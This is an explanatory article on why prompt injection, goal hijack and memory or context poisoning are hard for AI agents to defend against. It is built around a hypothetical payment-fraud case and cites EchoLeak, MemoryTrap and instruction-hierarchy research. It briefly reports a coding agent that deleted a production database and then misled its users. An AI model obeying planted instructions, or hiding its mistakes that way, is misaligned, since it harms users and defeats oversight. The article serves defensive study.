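# Why memory poisoning, context poisoning and goal hijack are regarded as the hardest risks of AI agents to defend against

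## What are memory poisoning, context poisoning and goal hijack?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that plans, calls tools and acts for a user. It may open files, search the web, send email or prepare a bank transfer using permissions the user has granted it, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Much of what an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or the operator (the company running the agent) could have written or altered, such as web pages, attachments and incoming mail.

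Memory poisoning, context poisoning and goal hijack are attacks that work through such text. A goal hijack makes an agent pursue an aim other than the one its user gave it. Context poisoning plants false or hostile material in what an agent reads while working, including the document stores it searches. Memory poisoning causes the agent to store such material, so that it affects later sessions. OWASP, a security community known for its top-ten lists of software risks, published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Goal hijack has its own entry in the list, and the two kinds of poisoning share another. OWASP (2025) describes the ten as the most critical security risks facing agentic systems.

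Suppose an accounts clerk works with an office assistant of this kind. The assistant reads suppliers' documents, keeps notes about each supplier, and prepares payments for the clerk to approve. A document arrives that names a real supplier but gives the attacker's bank account as the supplier's. In *Agentic Security* (2026), Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP list, sketches a similar fraud in which a poisoned memory entry influences the policy checks on a supplier payment, a finance assistant assures an operator that the payment has passed them, and the operator approves it.

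### How an agent arrives at an action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an office assistant can work in much the same way. Software around the model takes the user's request and builds a prompt, the text the model receives. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer to the user. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The model only produces text, and the surrounding software acts on that text to change a file or send an email.

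A model's context window is, strictly, the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) that one call can contain, counting input and output together. In writing about security, the term usually means all the text the model reads at one step, whatever its source. In Codex, that text starts with a system message, definitions of the available tools and a set of base instructions, followed by a description of what the agent may do on the machine, any standing instructions from the developer or user, a note on the working environment and finally the user's request. These items have roles that indicate how much weight their content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

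Tool output is added to the end of the list. In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram to be added to a project's README file (its introductory document), and the model calls a tool to read the file. The file's text becomes the next item in the prompt, so whoever wrote the README has written part of the model's input.

Codex normally keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation. This means a passage that enters at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, and can affect every decision in between. When a conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. Whether a hostile passage survives then depends on what the shorter list keeps.

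Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes two other relevant agent behaviors. An agent can keep references, such as file paths and web links, and load their contents only when needed, so nobody decides in advance exactly which documents it will read. It can also save notes outside the context window and retrieve them later. Anthropic's model Claude kept tallies and maps this way while playing Pokémon over thousands of steps, and after a context reset it read its notes and continued.

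When the clerk's assistant proposes a payment, its context window may hold the operator's system prompt, the clerk's request, the supplier's document and notes from earlier months. The assistant generates the proposal from all of that text together.

### Injection and hijack

Prompt injection is the usual way to exploit this arrangement. In the direct form, an attacker types hostile instructions to the model. In the indirect form, the attacker plants text in content the agent reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The attacker can do this without having an account on the system or talking to the agent, sometimes just by sending a document.

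If the planted text changes what the agent is trying to do, the result is a goal hijack. OWASP lists it as ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, where ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative. In the release-candidate wording that Sotiropoulos presented in January 2026, attackers "manipulate an agent's natural-language input to affect and alter its intended goals", and so steal data, manipulate outputs or take over workflows. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* uses almost the same sentence under the entry's final title.

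*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links this entry to EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the variant Sotiropoulos describes, an outsider sends an email into an organisation, and an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread. Text hidden in the email changes the task, and Copilot gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them out. The victim doesn't click on anything, and Copilot uses only permissions the victim has.

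Something similar could happen to the clerk. She asks the assistant to summarize the week's supplier documents, but the model mistakes a passage in one of them for an instruction, and the assistant prepares a transfer instead.

Injection is a method of attack and hijack is one possible result, so either can occur without the other. If a model ignores the planted text, there was an injection attempt but no hijack. An agent's goal may also shift without any single planted command. Velida, an engineer, includes deceptive tool outputs, messages between agents and gradual biasing over many turns among the possible routes in *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents*, a walk-through of ASI01.

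### Poisoning: false facts and stored facts

The supplier's document can state the false account number where an account number belongs, without containing any instruction. When the clerk asks for this month's payment to that supplier, the assistant prepares that payment, but to the wrong account. This is context poisoning, in which the assistant still pursues the clerk's goal but relies on a false fact. Fraudsters deceive human clerks in the same way with forged invoices. The attack can work even if the model does not confuse data with commands.

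OWASP lists this risk as ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning. The release candidate called it Memory and Context Injection. OWASP's definition, as Sotiropoulos presented it, is that "Adversaries poison RAG stores, memory, or context windows to plant false knowledge", to bias the agent's logic, or to set off hidden or risky behaviour across sessions or agents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the context window.

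That definition is broad, so it helps to ask who stored the false information. In memory poisoning, the agent stores it itself. For example, the clerk's assistant reads the false document in January and adds the account number to its notes on the supplier. In February a genuine invoice arrives, and the clerk opens a new session and asks for the payment. The assistant consults its notes and the money goes to the attacker, even though nothing hostile came in that month. A false page in a company's document collection may also mislead the assistant every day for a year, but the assistant did not put it there, and someone who finds the page can delete it.

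The line between context poisoning and memory poisoning is not always clear. Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* examines a hobby project, a chat agent for personal health data that saves whole conversations to a database and reloads one when the user chooses to continue it. A misleading message early in a chat can bias the replies that follow within the hour, which is context poisoning. If the conversation is reloaded two weeks later, the same unchanged message becomes memory poisoning. Velida thinks this delay makes the attack hard to detect and to trace to its origin.

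OWASP's co-lead for the ASI06 entry also emphasises persistence. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer only had to copy a code repository, let the agent help, and approve its suggestion to install missing packages. The malicious payload could then move from the project into the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, and from memory into the system prompt, where it could shape the agent's behaviour across sessions, projects and reboots. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which closed the particular path Cisco had reported.

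Attackers usually get in through injection. Hijack affects the agent's current task, and poisoning makes the effect last. A hijacked agent may also write hostile notes, which may hijack another task when an agent retrieves them months later.

### What an agent's memory consists of

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into short-term memory, which lasts only for the active session or context window, and long-term memory, which is kept in a persistent store and retrieved in later sessions. Attackers mainly target long-term memory because a change to it outlasts the session.

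Following earlier work by Hu and colleagues, Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as preferences, policies or, in the clerk's office, a supplier's account number. Experience memory records past actions and their results, for example that the assistant matched an invoice to a purchase order in March and the payment went through. Procedural memory holds reusable steps that the agent follows when a task seems to fit, such as a routine for the monthly payment run. Dash and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory more damaging because it directly governs what the agent does, while facts and precedents only inform its reasoning. For example, a false step in the payment routine could affect every supplier, whereas a false account number diverts only one supplier's money.

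They write the whole memory system as a triple:

M = (S, W, R)

S is the store. The write function W: C → S takes a context and produces an update to the store, and the retrieval function R: Q → P(E) takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. Here C is the set of possible contexts, Q the set of queries, E the set of entries and P(E) the set of all subsets of E.

In the supplier fraud, the assistant's context c contains the false document in January. W operates on the whole context, including its untrusted parts, so applying it to c adds an entry with the false account number, and the store S becomes S′. In February the clerk's request produces a query q, and R(q) returns that entry to a new context window that no longer contains the document. Dash and colleagues observe that agents retrieve entries without verifying where they came from, and that current systems have no robust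 way of recording provenance, meaning where information originated and what it was derived from. The routes by which text gets through W are called write channels, and an attacker may have several to choose from.

They say this also distinguishes memory poisoning from ordinary prompt injection, because an injected instruction has to be in the context window each time it takes effect, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write to memory.

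Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once S′ contains the statement the attacker wanted, or a paraphrase with the same meaning. To steal a payment, the attacker also needs the agent to retrieve the entry and act on it. Other studies define success differently, so an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated aim in a test) means little unless the reader knows that aim.

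### The attacker

Researchers usually assume that the attacker is an outsider who can only place content where the agent will read it. The attacker described by Dash and colleagues cannot read or edit the agent's memory, change the system prompt, pose as the user or observe the agent's reasoning. The attacker also does not know which model the agent runs on or what its memory already contains. Such an attacker can only put text into web pages, documents, emails or tool outputs, and use what the product's public documentation reveals.

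These powers are weak, which makes results obtained with them more convincing. Some earlier demonstrations of memory poisoning gave the attacker direct access to the memory store, which few outsiders would have in practice. However, Dash and colleagues exclude malicious users and memory stores shared by several people, and an accounts department could easily have both.

In the clerk's case, the attacker sends one document and does nothing more. The attack works only if the assistant chooses to save the false account number, then retrieves it for a later request and uses it. The attacker can write the document to make these steps more likely. After that, only the clerk can stop the payment, and she sees a payment to a supplier she knows.

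## Who calls these the hardest agentic risks, and on what evidence?

None of the best-known public assessments of agentic risk ranks the risks by how hard they are to defend against. Anyone arguing that goal hijack, memory poisoning and context poisoning are the hardest has to draw on lists of the most important risks, statements by security agencies and AI companies, and a few reports from outside the laboratory. Some of this material supports the claim fairly well, but some of it has little to do with how hard the risks are to defend against.

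### What OWASP's rankings measure

OWASP's agentic list ranks Agent Goal Hijack first and Memory and Context Poisoning sixth. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on the list, which OWASP presents as a guide to the most critical risks. Sotiropoulos says it is meant to focus attention on the top risks, using real incidents, exploits and expert opinion. The project also consulted outside organisations, including Airbus, JPMorgan and NIST, the US standards agency.

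A list like this helps a security team decide where to look first. A risk can deserve that attention because it is common or does a lot of damage, and still be easy to fix, as with factory-set passwords that nobody changes. If the order did measure difficulty, it would count against half of the claim, because memory poisoning comes after tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, supply-chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution.

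OWASP also keeps an older list for applications built on language models, whether or not they act as agents. Its third edition came out on 4 August 2026, and OWASP (2026) reports that the research for it used thousands of real incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Practitioners' views of the second-ranked risk, disclosure of sensitive information, closely matched the incident record.

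OWASP explains the gap by saying that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers mostly had easier ways in, or if victims didn't recognise injections. The incident record isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. If OWASP is right, teams' defences against injection are having some success, though they take a lot of effort.

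In its advice on prompt injection, OWASP comes closer to saying how hard the problem is to defend against. It recommends that developers assume the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and restrict in advance what the model may do and where its output may go. Security engineers plan for failure in other systems too, but here OWASP advises them to assume it will happen.

### What six national agencies wrote

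On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first guidance from these countries specifically on agentic AI. The agencies' guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, none legally binding.

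The agencies do not rank prompt injection as the hardest risk. Second-hand accounts have credited them with calling it the most persistent and difficult-to-fix threat to agents, but those words do not appear in the guidance. The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They describe prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models and as one of several ways to exploit an agent's behaviour. The data poisoning they describe is the corruption of training data, although they also warn that text from tools and memory enters the context window and gives attackers more ways to attack.

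When CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the guidance, it gave privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and accountability gaps as examples of new risks. The announcement did not mention injection or memory.

The agencies sometimes comment on difficulty, but usually in relation to other risks. They consider compromised third-party components "very difficult to detect" because agentic systems are opaque. They also describe misbehaviour that spreads from one compromised agent as hard to attribute and contain. They recommend filters and validation for hostile input, and expect these to "partially mitigate" many common risks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, has separately judged that prompt injection may be worse than SQL injection, an older attack on databases, but this compares it with a risk to ordinary software, not with other agentic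 risks.

Their general advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the clerk's payment assistant. They base this advice on all five groups of risk, so it is poor evidence that any one group is the hardest to defend against.

### Statements from the AI industry

The best argument about how hard these risks are to defend against comes from *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief published in June 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The Forum divides an agent into layers. The model is at the centre, surrounded by system-level guardrails, the tools, and the harness, which is the software that manages prompts, memory and multi-step tool use.

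The Forum considers conventional deterministic controls well suited to the execution environment and access to tools. Ordinary software enforces these controls whatever the model outputs, for instance by blocking a program from certain files or network addresses. The model and the harness, however, fail in probabilistic and hard-to-predict ways that traditional security methods were not designed to handle.

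In the clerk's office, the operator can require her approval for every payment, and software will enforce that rule whatever a supplier's document contains. The operator has no comparable rule to control which sentences in the document the model treats as true. A goal hijack takes effect in the model, and memory poisoning targets the memory that the harness manages, so both attacks fall in the layers the Forum considers unpredictable. The Forum adds that changes in behaviour caused by a corrupted memory are difficult to detect.

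The Forum reasons about where failures arise but provides no measurements to support this reasoning. It acknowledges that many problems in agent security still lack standard benchmarks or adversarial testing methods. It also considers the harness a natural place for monitoring and enforcement because every action the agent takes passes through it, so conventional controls can still be applied there.

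Another problem with the argument is that it singles out layers rather than attacks. An agent that misunderstands a harmless request also goes wrong in the model, with no attacker involved. The Forum names misaligned actions as the chief security challenge. It uses that term for any consequential action outside the agent's intended scope, whether caused by an injection, a badly framed instruction or accumulated errors.

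Gavish (2026), of Google's generative-AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on." He argues that capable models, more automation and a wide range of content together give attackers a constantly changing field to work in. His statement carries some weight because a vendor has little to gain from admitting this about its own product. However, he discusses only indirect prompt injection and does not compare it with other risks to agents.

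### The rival candidates

Supply-chain compromise is arguably at least as hard to defend against. Agents load tools and connectors that other people wrote, sometimes during a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give an example close to the clerk's situation. An organisation lets a procurement agent use its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all the agent's privileges and can change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. For the clerk, this would be as bad as a false account number in the assistant's notes, and no easier to notice.

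Defenders have familiar methods here. The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks, and the Forum describes testing unlisted tools in a sandbox (an isolated environment) before they touch real data. These methods can fail, but they give defenders something definite to check, whereas nobody can draw up an approved list of the sentences a supplier may write.

The categories also overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate the supply-chain entry with an exploit involving a connector between agents and GitHub, the code-hosting site. In the version Sotiropoulos describes, the tool returns text that suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. This is an indirect prompt injection delivered through a tool. The Frontier Model Forum likewise treats a compromised tool as both a source of malicious code and a route for injection.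 Whether supply-chain compromise is harder to defend against than goal hijack therefore depends partly on how one classifies the cases that are both.

In a cascading failure, one agent makes a mistake, or an attacker corrupts it, and other agents accept its output and act on it. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes normal network traffic for an attack, and the defensive agents downstream shut down systems in response. The six agencies argue that analysing components one at a time is not enough, because the risk often comes from how they interact. This is a serious reason to think cascades are hard to prevent, since each agent might pass its own tests. But the evidence so far is thin. The examples from Sotiropoulos and the agencies are hypothetical, and when Sotiropoulos and colleagues launched the list, they named a case for six of the ten entries but none for cascading failures.

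Agents can also exceed their bounds without any attacker. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a reboot. OWASP cites a real incident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database, then produced misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion. Filters for hostile text can't catch such failures because there is no hostile text. Testing may miss them too, since the agencies warn that agents can behave differently while being evaluated.

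This last risk is easier to address in one respect, because no attacker is working against the fix. If developers find that an agent deletes databases under certain conditions, they can block the deletion and test the same conditions again. An attacker who meets a new defence can rewrite the document and try again. But an attacker needs a way to reach the agent, whereas an agent can misread its task during ordinary use. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

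None of these organisations offers a systematic comparison of the risks. Such a comparison would expose the same agents to each kind of failure, with similar defensive effort against each, and measure how often the agents still failed and how much the defences reduced their useful work. The agencies think current evaluation methods are so sensitive to wording and setting that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible". For now, the claim that one risk is harder to defend against than another therefore rests on expert judgement, which may still be sound.

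### MemoryTrap, a demonstration

Outside the laboratory, a researcher's demonstration shows that an attack can work on a real product, and a count of attempts shows that somebody wants it to work, but neither shows that anyone has been harmed. Sotiropoulos and colleagues do not distinguish demonstrations and attempts from actual harm when they describe all ten risks as the "lived experience" of early adopters. The Replit deletion fits that description, but security researchers, not criminals, developed the EchoLeak exploit and the attack on Google Gemini's memory that illustrates the poisoning entry.

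MemoryTrap, the compromise of Claude Code's memory, was also a demonstration. Cisco traced the weakness to the authority the software gave stored notes. In the version the researchers tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files directly into the system prompt, and the model followed them as though the user had written them. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to start every reply with a set phrase, and the agent complied every time. They then planted bad security practices. When they asked where to keep an API key, a kind of password that programs use, the agent gave no warning and recommended a source file that would become part of the project's saved history.

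Cisco calls this memory poisoning, but a script, not the model, wrote the false notes during a software installation that the user had approved. The attacker therefore had to run code on the developer's machine, which requires much more access than placing a sentence where an agent will read it. Anthropic raised a related objection when Cisco reported the problem. It regards the user's account on the machine as fully trusted, deliberately allows scripts running under that account to change settings and memories, and holds users responsible for checking what they install. On this view, MemoryTrap was a supply-chain compromise that used memory.

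Both descriptions seem fair. Malicious packages are an old problem, and memory added persistence. Cisco judges that Anthropic significantly reduced the problem by removing user memories from the system prompt. The agent still keeps memories, but they no longer have the same authority over the model's core instructions.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), the Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes how a single poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents. Cisco's own account mentions bad practices spreading to other team members only as something an attacker could achieve. The co-lead of OWASP's memory-poisoning entry also works at Cisco and counts MemoryTrap as Cisco's own research, so MemoryTrap and the entry are not fully independent evidence.

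### Attempts on real users

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) documents something closer to an attack on the public. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant a promotional message in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

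The companies mostly used website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, which asked it to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. If the clerk clicked such a button on one of her suppliers' sites, her assistant might favour that supplier months later when she asked it to compare quotes.

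In this route, unlike the false invoice, the planted text arrives as part of the user's own request rather than inside a document the assistant is reading. A defence that treats documents as suspect and the user's words as trustworthy would wrongly treat the planted text as trustworthy.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the message. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its Copilot assistant. The study is still the clearest evidence that people outside research want to write to other people's AI memories, and that doing so takes little skill. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including website plugins, whose makers market them as a way to get a site cited more often in AI answers.

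Google researchers looked for planted instructions on the public web using Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages. They first searched for known injection phrases, but most of the matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection. To filter these out, they had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and they checked the results by hand.

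Most of the rest were fairly harmless. Some site owners had planted pranks, such as telling the assistant to change its tone. Others wanted to improve AI summaries of their pages, promote their business or keep AI agents away. A small number of pages carried instructions to steal data or delete the reader's files. Google judged these unsophisticated and thought the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed. It found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

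The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives this as a relative increase, so the number of pages could still be small. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can now automate more of their work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of such pages in the same week.

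Google's method would tend to miss the most capable attackers because it searches for familiar phrases, and Google acknowledges that it may have missed uncommon ones. It would not find the clerk's false invoice, which contains no instruction. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a crawl of public pages does not reach private email, which is how the EchoLeak text arrived.

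## Why can a language model not reliably separate instructions from data?

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers found a fix that works. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the clerk's office has a web form that looks up a supplier's phone number, and the programmer builds each command by pasting whatever the clerk types between two quotation marks. For Acme Ltd, the database receives:

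`SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Acme Ltd'`

That works until she looks up O'Brien Ltd:

`SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'O'Brien Ltd'`

The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, so it reads the name as O and parses the rest as part of the command. Here that only causes an error. In SQL injection, an attacker writes the input so that the text after the quotation mark is a working command.

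A parameterised query prevents this. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name:

`SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The database parses the command first, which fixes what the command will do. The program then sends the name separately, and the database only compares it with the names in the table, so the apostrophe is just another character. The programmer doesn't need to guess what an attacker might type, because no text in that position can become a command.

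### Why a model has no placeholder

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens and uses all of it to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Everything in the context window, including the supplier's document, goes through the same computation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post. A database engine handles commands and data differently, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

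Developers mark the boundary between instructions and data with delimiters, such as XML tags around a document, or with role markers, which are reserved tokens that show where a system message, a user's message or a tool's output begins. The model learns what these marks mean in training, much as it learns punctuation. Training can make it less likely to obey instructions that follow a tool marker, but no step in the computation prevents it from obeying them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

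Delimiters are ordinary text, so an attacker can type them. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which compares published defences, classifies delimiters and written warnings as "forgeable text". Reserved markers are harder to forge because the software can prevent a document's contents from producing them.

Even a genuine role marker may have less effect than a passage's style on the role a model assigns to it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured the role a model assigns to each token using probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The researchers trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. The passages containing the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning,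 and 83% after the researchers removed every marker. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

The gardening test used one conversation and one fairly small model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models when they put user-style text under a tool marker. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks also succeeded more often when the probes measured more confusion, from 2% of the time at the lowest level to 70% at the highest.

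Markers still have some influence, which creates another risk. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), training teaches models to give more weight to text under a privileged marker. If the surrounding software wrongly places a document under such a marker, the document's author gains authority they should not have. The MemoryTrap demonstration showed this kind of weakness in Claude Code, which loaded stored notes into the system prompt.

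### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. In the textbook case, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to the system's billing file, and it also let users name a file for its debugging output. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. Engineers can fix such a program by making it use the user's permissions when it handles the user's request, so that the write fails.

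David C thinks a language model is a deputy of this kind, but an "inherently confusable" one. The clerk's assistant can prepare payments, which the supplier has no permission to do. To fix the assistant the way one fixes the compiler, the software would have to determine whether a payment request came from the clerk or from the document. But the model generates the request from the whole sequence, so the request doesn't show its source. David C concludes that developers can make injection less likely and less harmful but may never eliminate it, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The post recommends deterministic safeguards and repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's.

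This argument shows that the distinction between instructions and data isn't built in, but a model may still be able to learn it. Next-token prediction doesn't build in the difference between French and English either, and models seldom mix them up. However, attackers can profit from finding the rare data that a model mistakes for instructions, while nobody profits from finding text that it mistakes for French. A learned distinction can work very well on ordinary text and still fail against people who search for the exceptions.

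### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that the problem is unavoidable. They describe a model as a function that turns tokens into vectors, using one embedding table for all of them, and then turns the vectors into probabilities over actions. The input is s‖u, a trusted instruction s followed by untrusted text u. Some of the actions are control decisions: whether to refuse, authorise a tool call, route a request to a policy or write to memory. If C(s‖u) stands for the probabilities the model gives to these decisions, the model has what they call Semantic-Faithful Control when, for every s, u and u′,

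if u and u′ have the same meaning, then C(s‖u) = C(s‖u′)

Untrusted text may affect an assistant's decision only through its meaning. For example, whether an invoice is dated "3 March" or "March 3" shouldn't affect whether the assistant prepares a payment.

The theorem applies when trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal computation, no tamper-proof mechanism tracks which is which, and that shared computation also produces the control decisions. An ordinary chat model meets all three conditions.

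One component of the proof, provenance recovery, limits how well anyone could work out where a piece of text came from using only its internal representation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the smallest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for two identical distributions to 1 for two that never overlap. At TV = 0.9, even the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time. Some overlap is certain at the embedding stage, since the word "invoice" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. In later layers each vector also reflects the surrounding text, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it.

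Control-path exposure concerns attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions. The state that leads to the next action depends on a weighted sum over earlier positions, some trusted and some untrusted. If the untrusted positions have any weight, the supplier's document enters the computation that determines whether the assistant pays. They need some weight for the assistant to read the amount due.

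The remaining component is finite coverage in training. Paraphrase, translation, formatting and unusual characters give any text a practically endless number of variants with the same meaning. Developers can train and test a model on only finitely many of them, and correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues argue that untrusted text reaches the control decision and nothing inside the model can identify it perfectly, so any defence inside the model has to rely on boundaries learned in training. Some variant u* lies outside what training has covered. They conclude that the property fails on u*, and that perfect prevention of prompt injection is therefore impossible within such a model.

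### What the proof supports

The last step doesn't follow. Finite coverage shows that training can't certify what the model does on u*, but the model may still do the right thing there. For example, a model that has learned to refuse every request meets the theorem's conditions, yet it has Semantic-Faithful Control because its control decisions never vary. This model is useless, but it shows that the premises don't force a failure. Two of the paper's additional assumptions would exclude it, but Pant and colleagues say the main result doesn't need them. The argument does support the weaker claim that finite training alone can't guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control.

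An assistant can also satisfy Semantic-Faithful Control and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. If it obeys every payment instruction it finds in a document, however the author words it, its decisions depend only on meaning, as the property requires, but anyone who can send it a document can hijack it. The property offers no protection against harmful data that contains no instruction, such as a false account number in an invoice, because the false number changes the invoice's meaning too.

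To support the assumed overlap, Pant and colleagues compared system prompts with user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The distance between the two was 0.61 at the embedding stage, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at the last layer. However, they measured this distance as maximum mean discrepancy, not total variation distance. Two distributions that don't overlap at all can produce values like these, so these results don't confirm the assumption.

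The theorem doesn't cover three kinds of design: models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models with hard limits on which positions can attend to which, and systems in which software outside the model makes the control decisions. These designs aren't necessarily secure, and they may not be useful either, since a limit that kept documents out of every control decision would also stop the assistant from acting on an invoice.

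The theorem also doesn't set a minimum failure rate, so the error rate could be above zero but as low as one in a billion. Pant and colleagues expect the error to approach that of a coin toss as attackers get more computing power, but they call this an empirical expectation and haven't proved it. The better reason to worry about even a low failure rate is that attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is about 63%.

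Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, make a similar point with the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running anything stored in a region marked as data. They doubt that anyone could build memory protection on a no-execute bit that worked only most of the time. If a check correctly denies access in 99% of cases, an attacker can look for the other 1%.

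A different impossibility argument would hold even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, consider two situations that look identical to the agent. An email might truthfully state that the department head has approved a refund, or an attacker might have written the same sentence. The agent must therefore act with the same probability p in both situations. The attack succeeds with probability p, and the agent blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so no training can reduce both.

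This argument seems sound, but it depends on the two situations being indistinguishable, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown such pairs will always exist. If the agent can check with the department head before acting, it can tell the two situations apart, but an agent that checks everything saves its user little time.

### Teaching a model to rank its sources

Developers have tried to train models to distinguish instructions from data. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that a model should rank instructions by their source, with the developer's system message above the user's messages and both above the output of tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales bot should agree to a customer's request to speak Spanish but not to a request to sell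 a car for a dollar.

To teach the model to follow harmless instructions, the researchers took requests such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, split them up and placed the parts at different levels of authority. They trained the model to answer as though the whole request had come from the highest level. For hostile instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen them. They also trained it to ignore every instruction found on a web page or in other tool output.

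OpenAI has since added the separate developer rank seen in Codex, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule for conflicts formally. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set of responses that the instructions at rank i allow. Starting from the top rank,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response belongs to both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

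If the clerk has told her assistant to pay only the accounts on file, the assistant disregards a document that requests payment to a new account, because it can't follow both instructions. But a document might ask the assistant to send a copy of its reply to another address, which conflicts with nothing the clerk said. Taken literally, the rule requires the assistant to comply. A developer can prevent this with a higher-ranked instruction to ignore all requests in documents, but the assistant will then ignore reasonable requests too.

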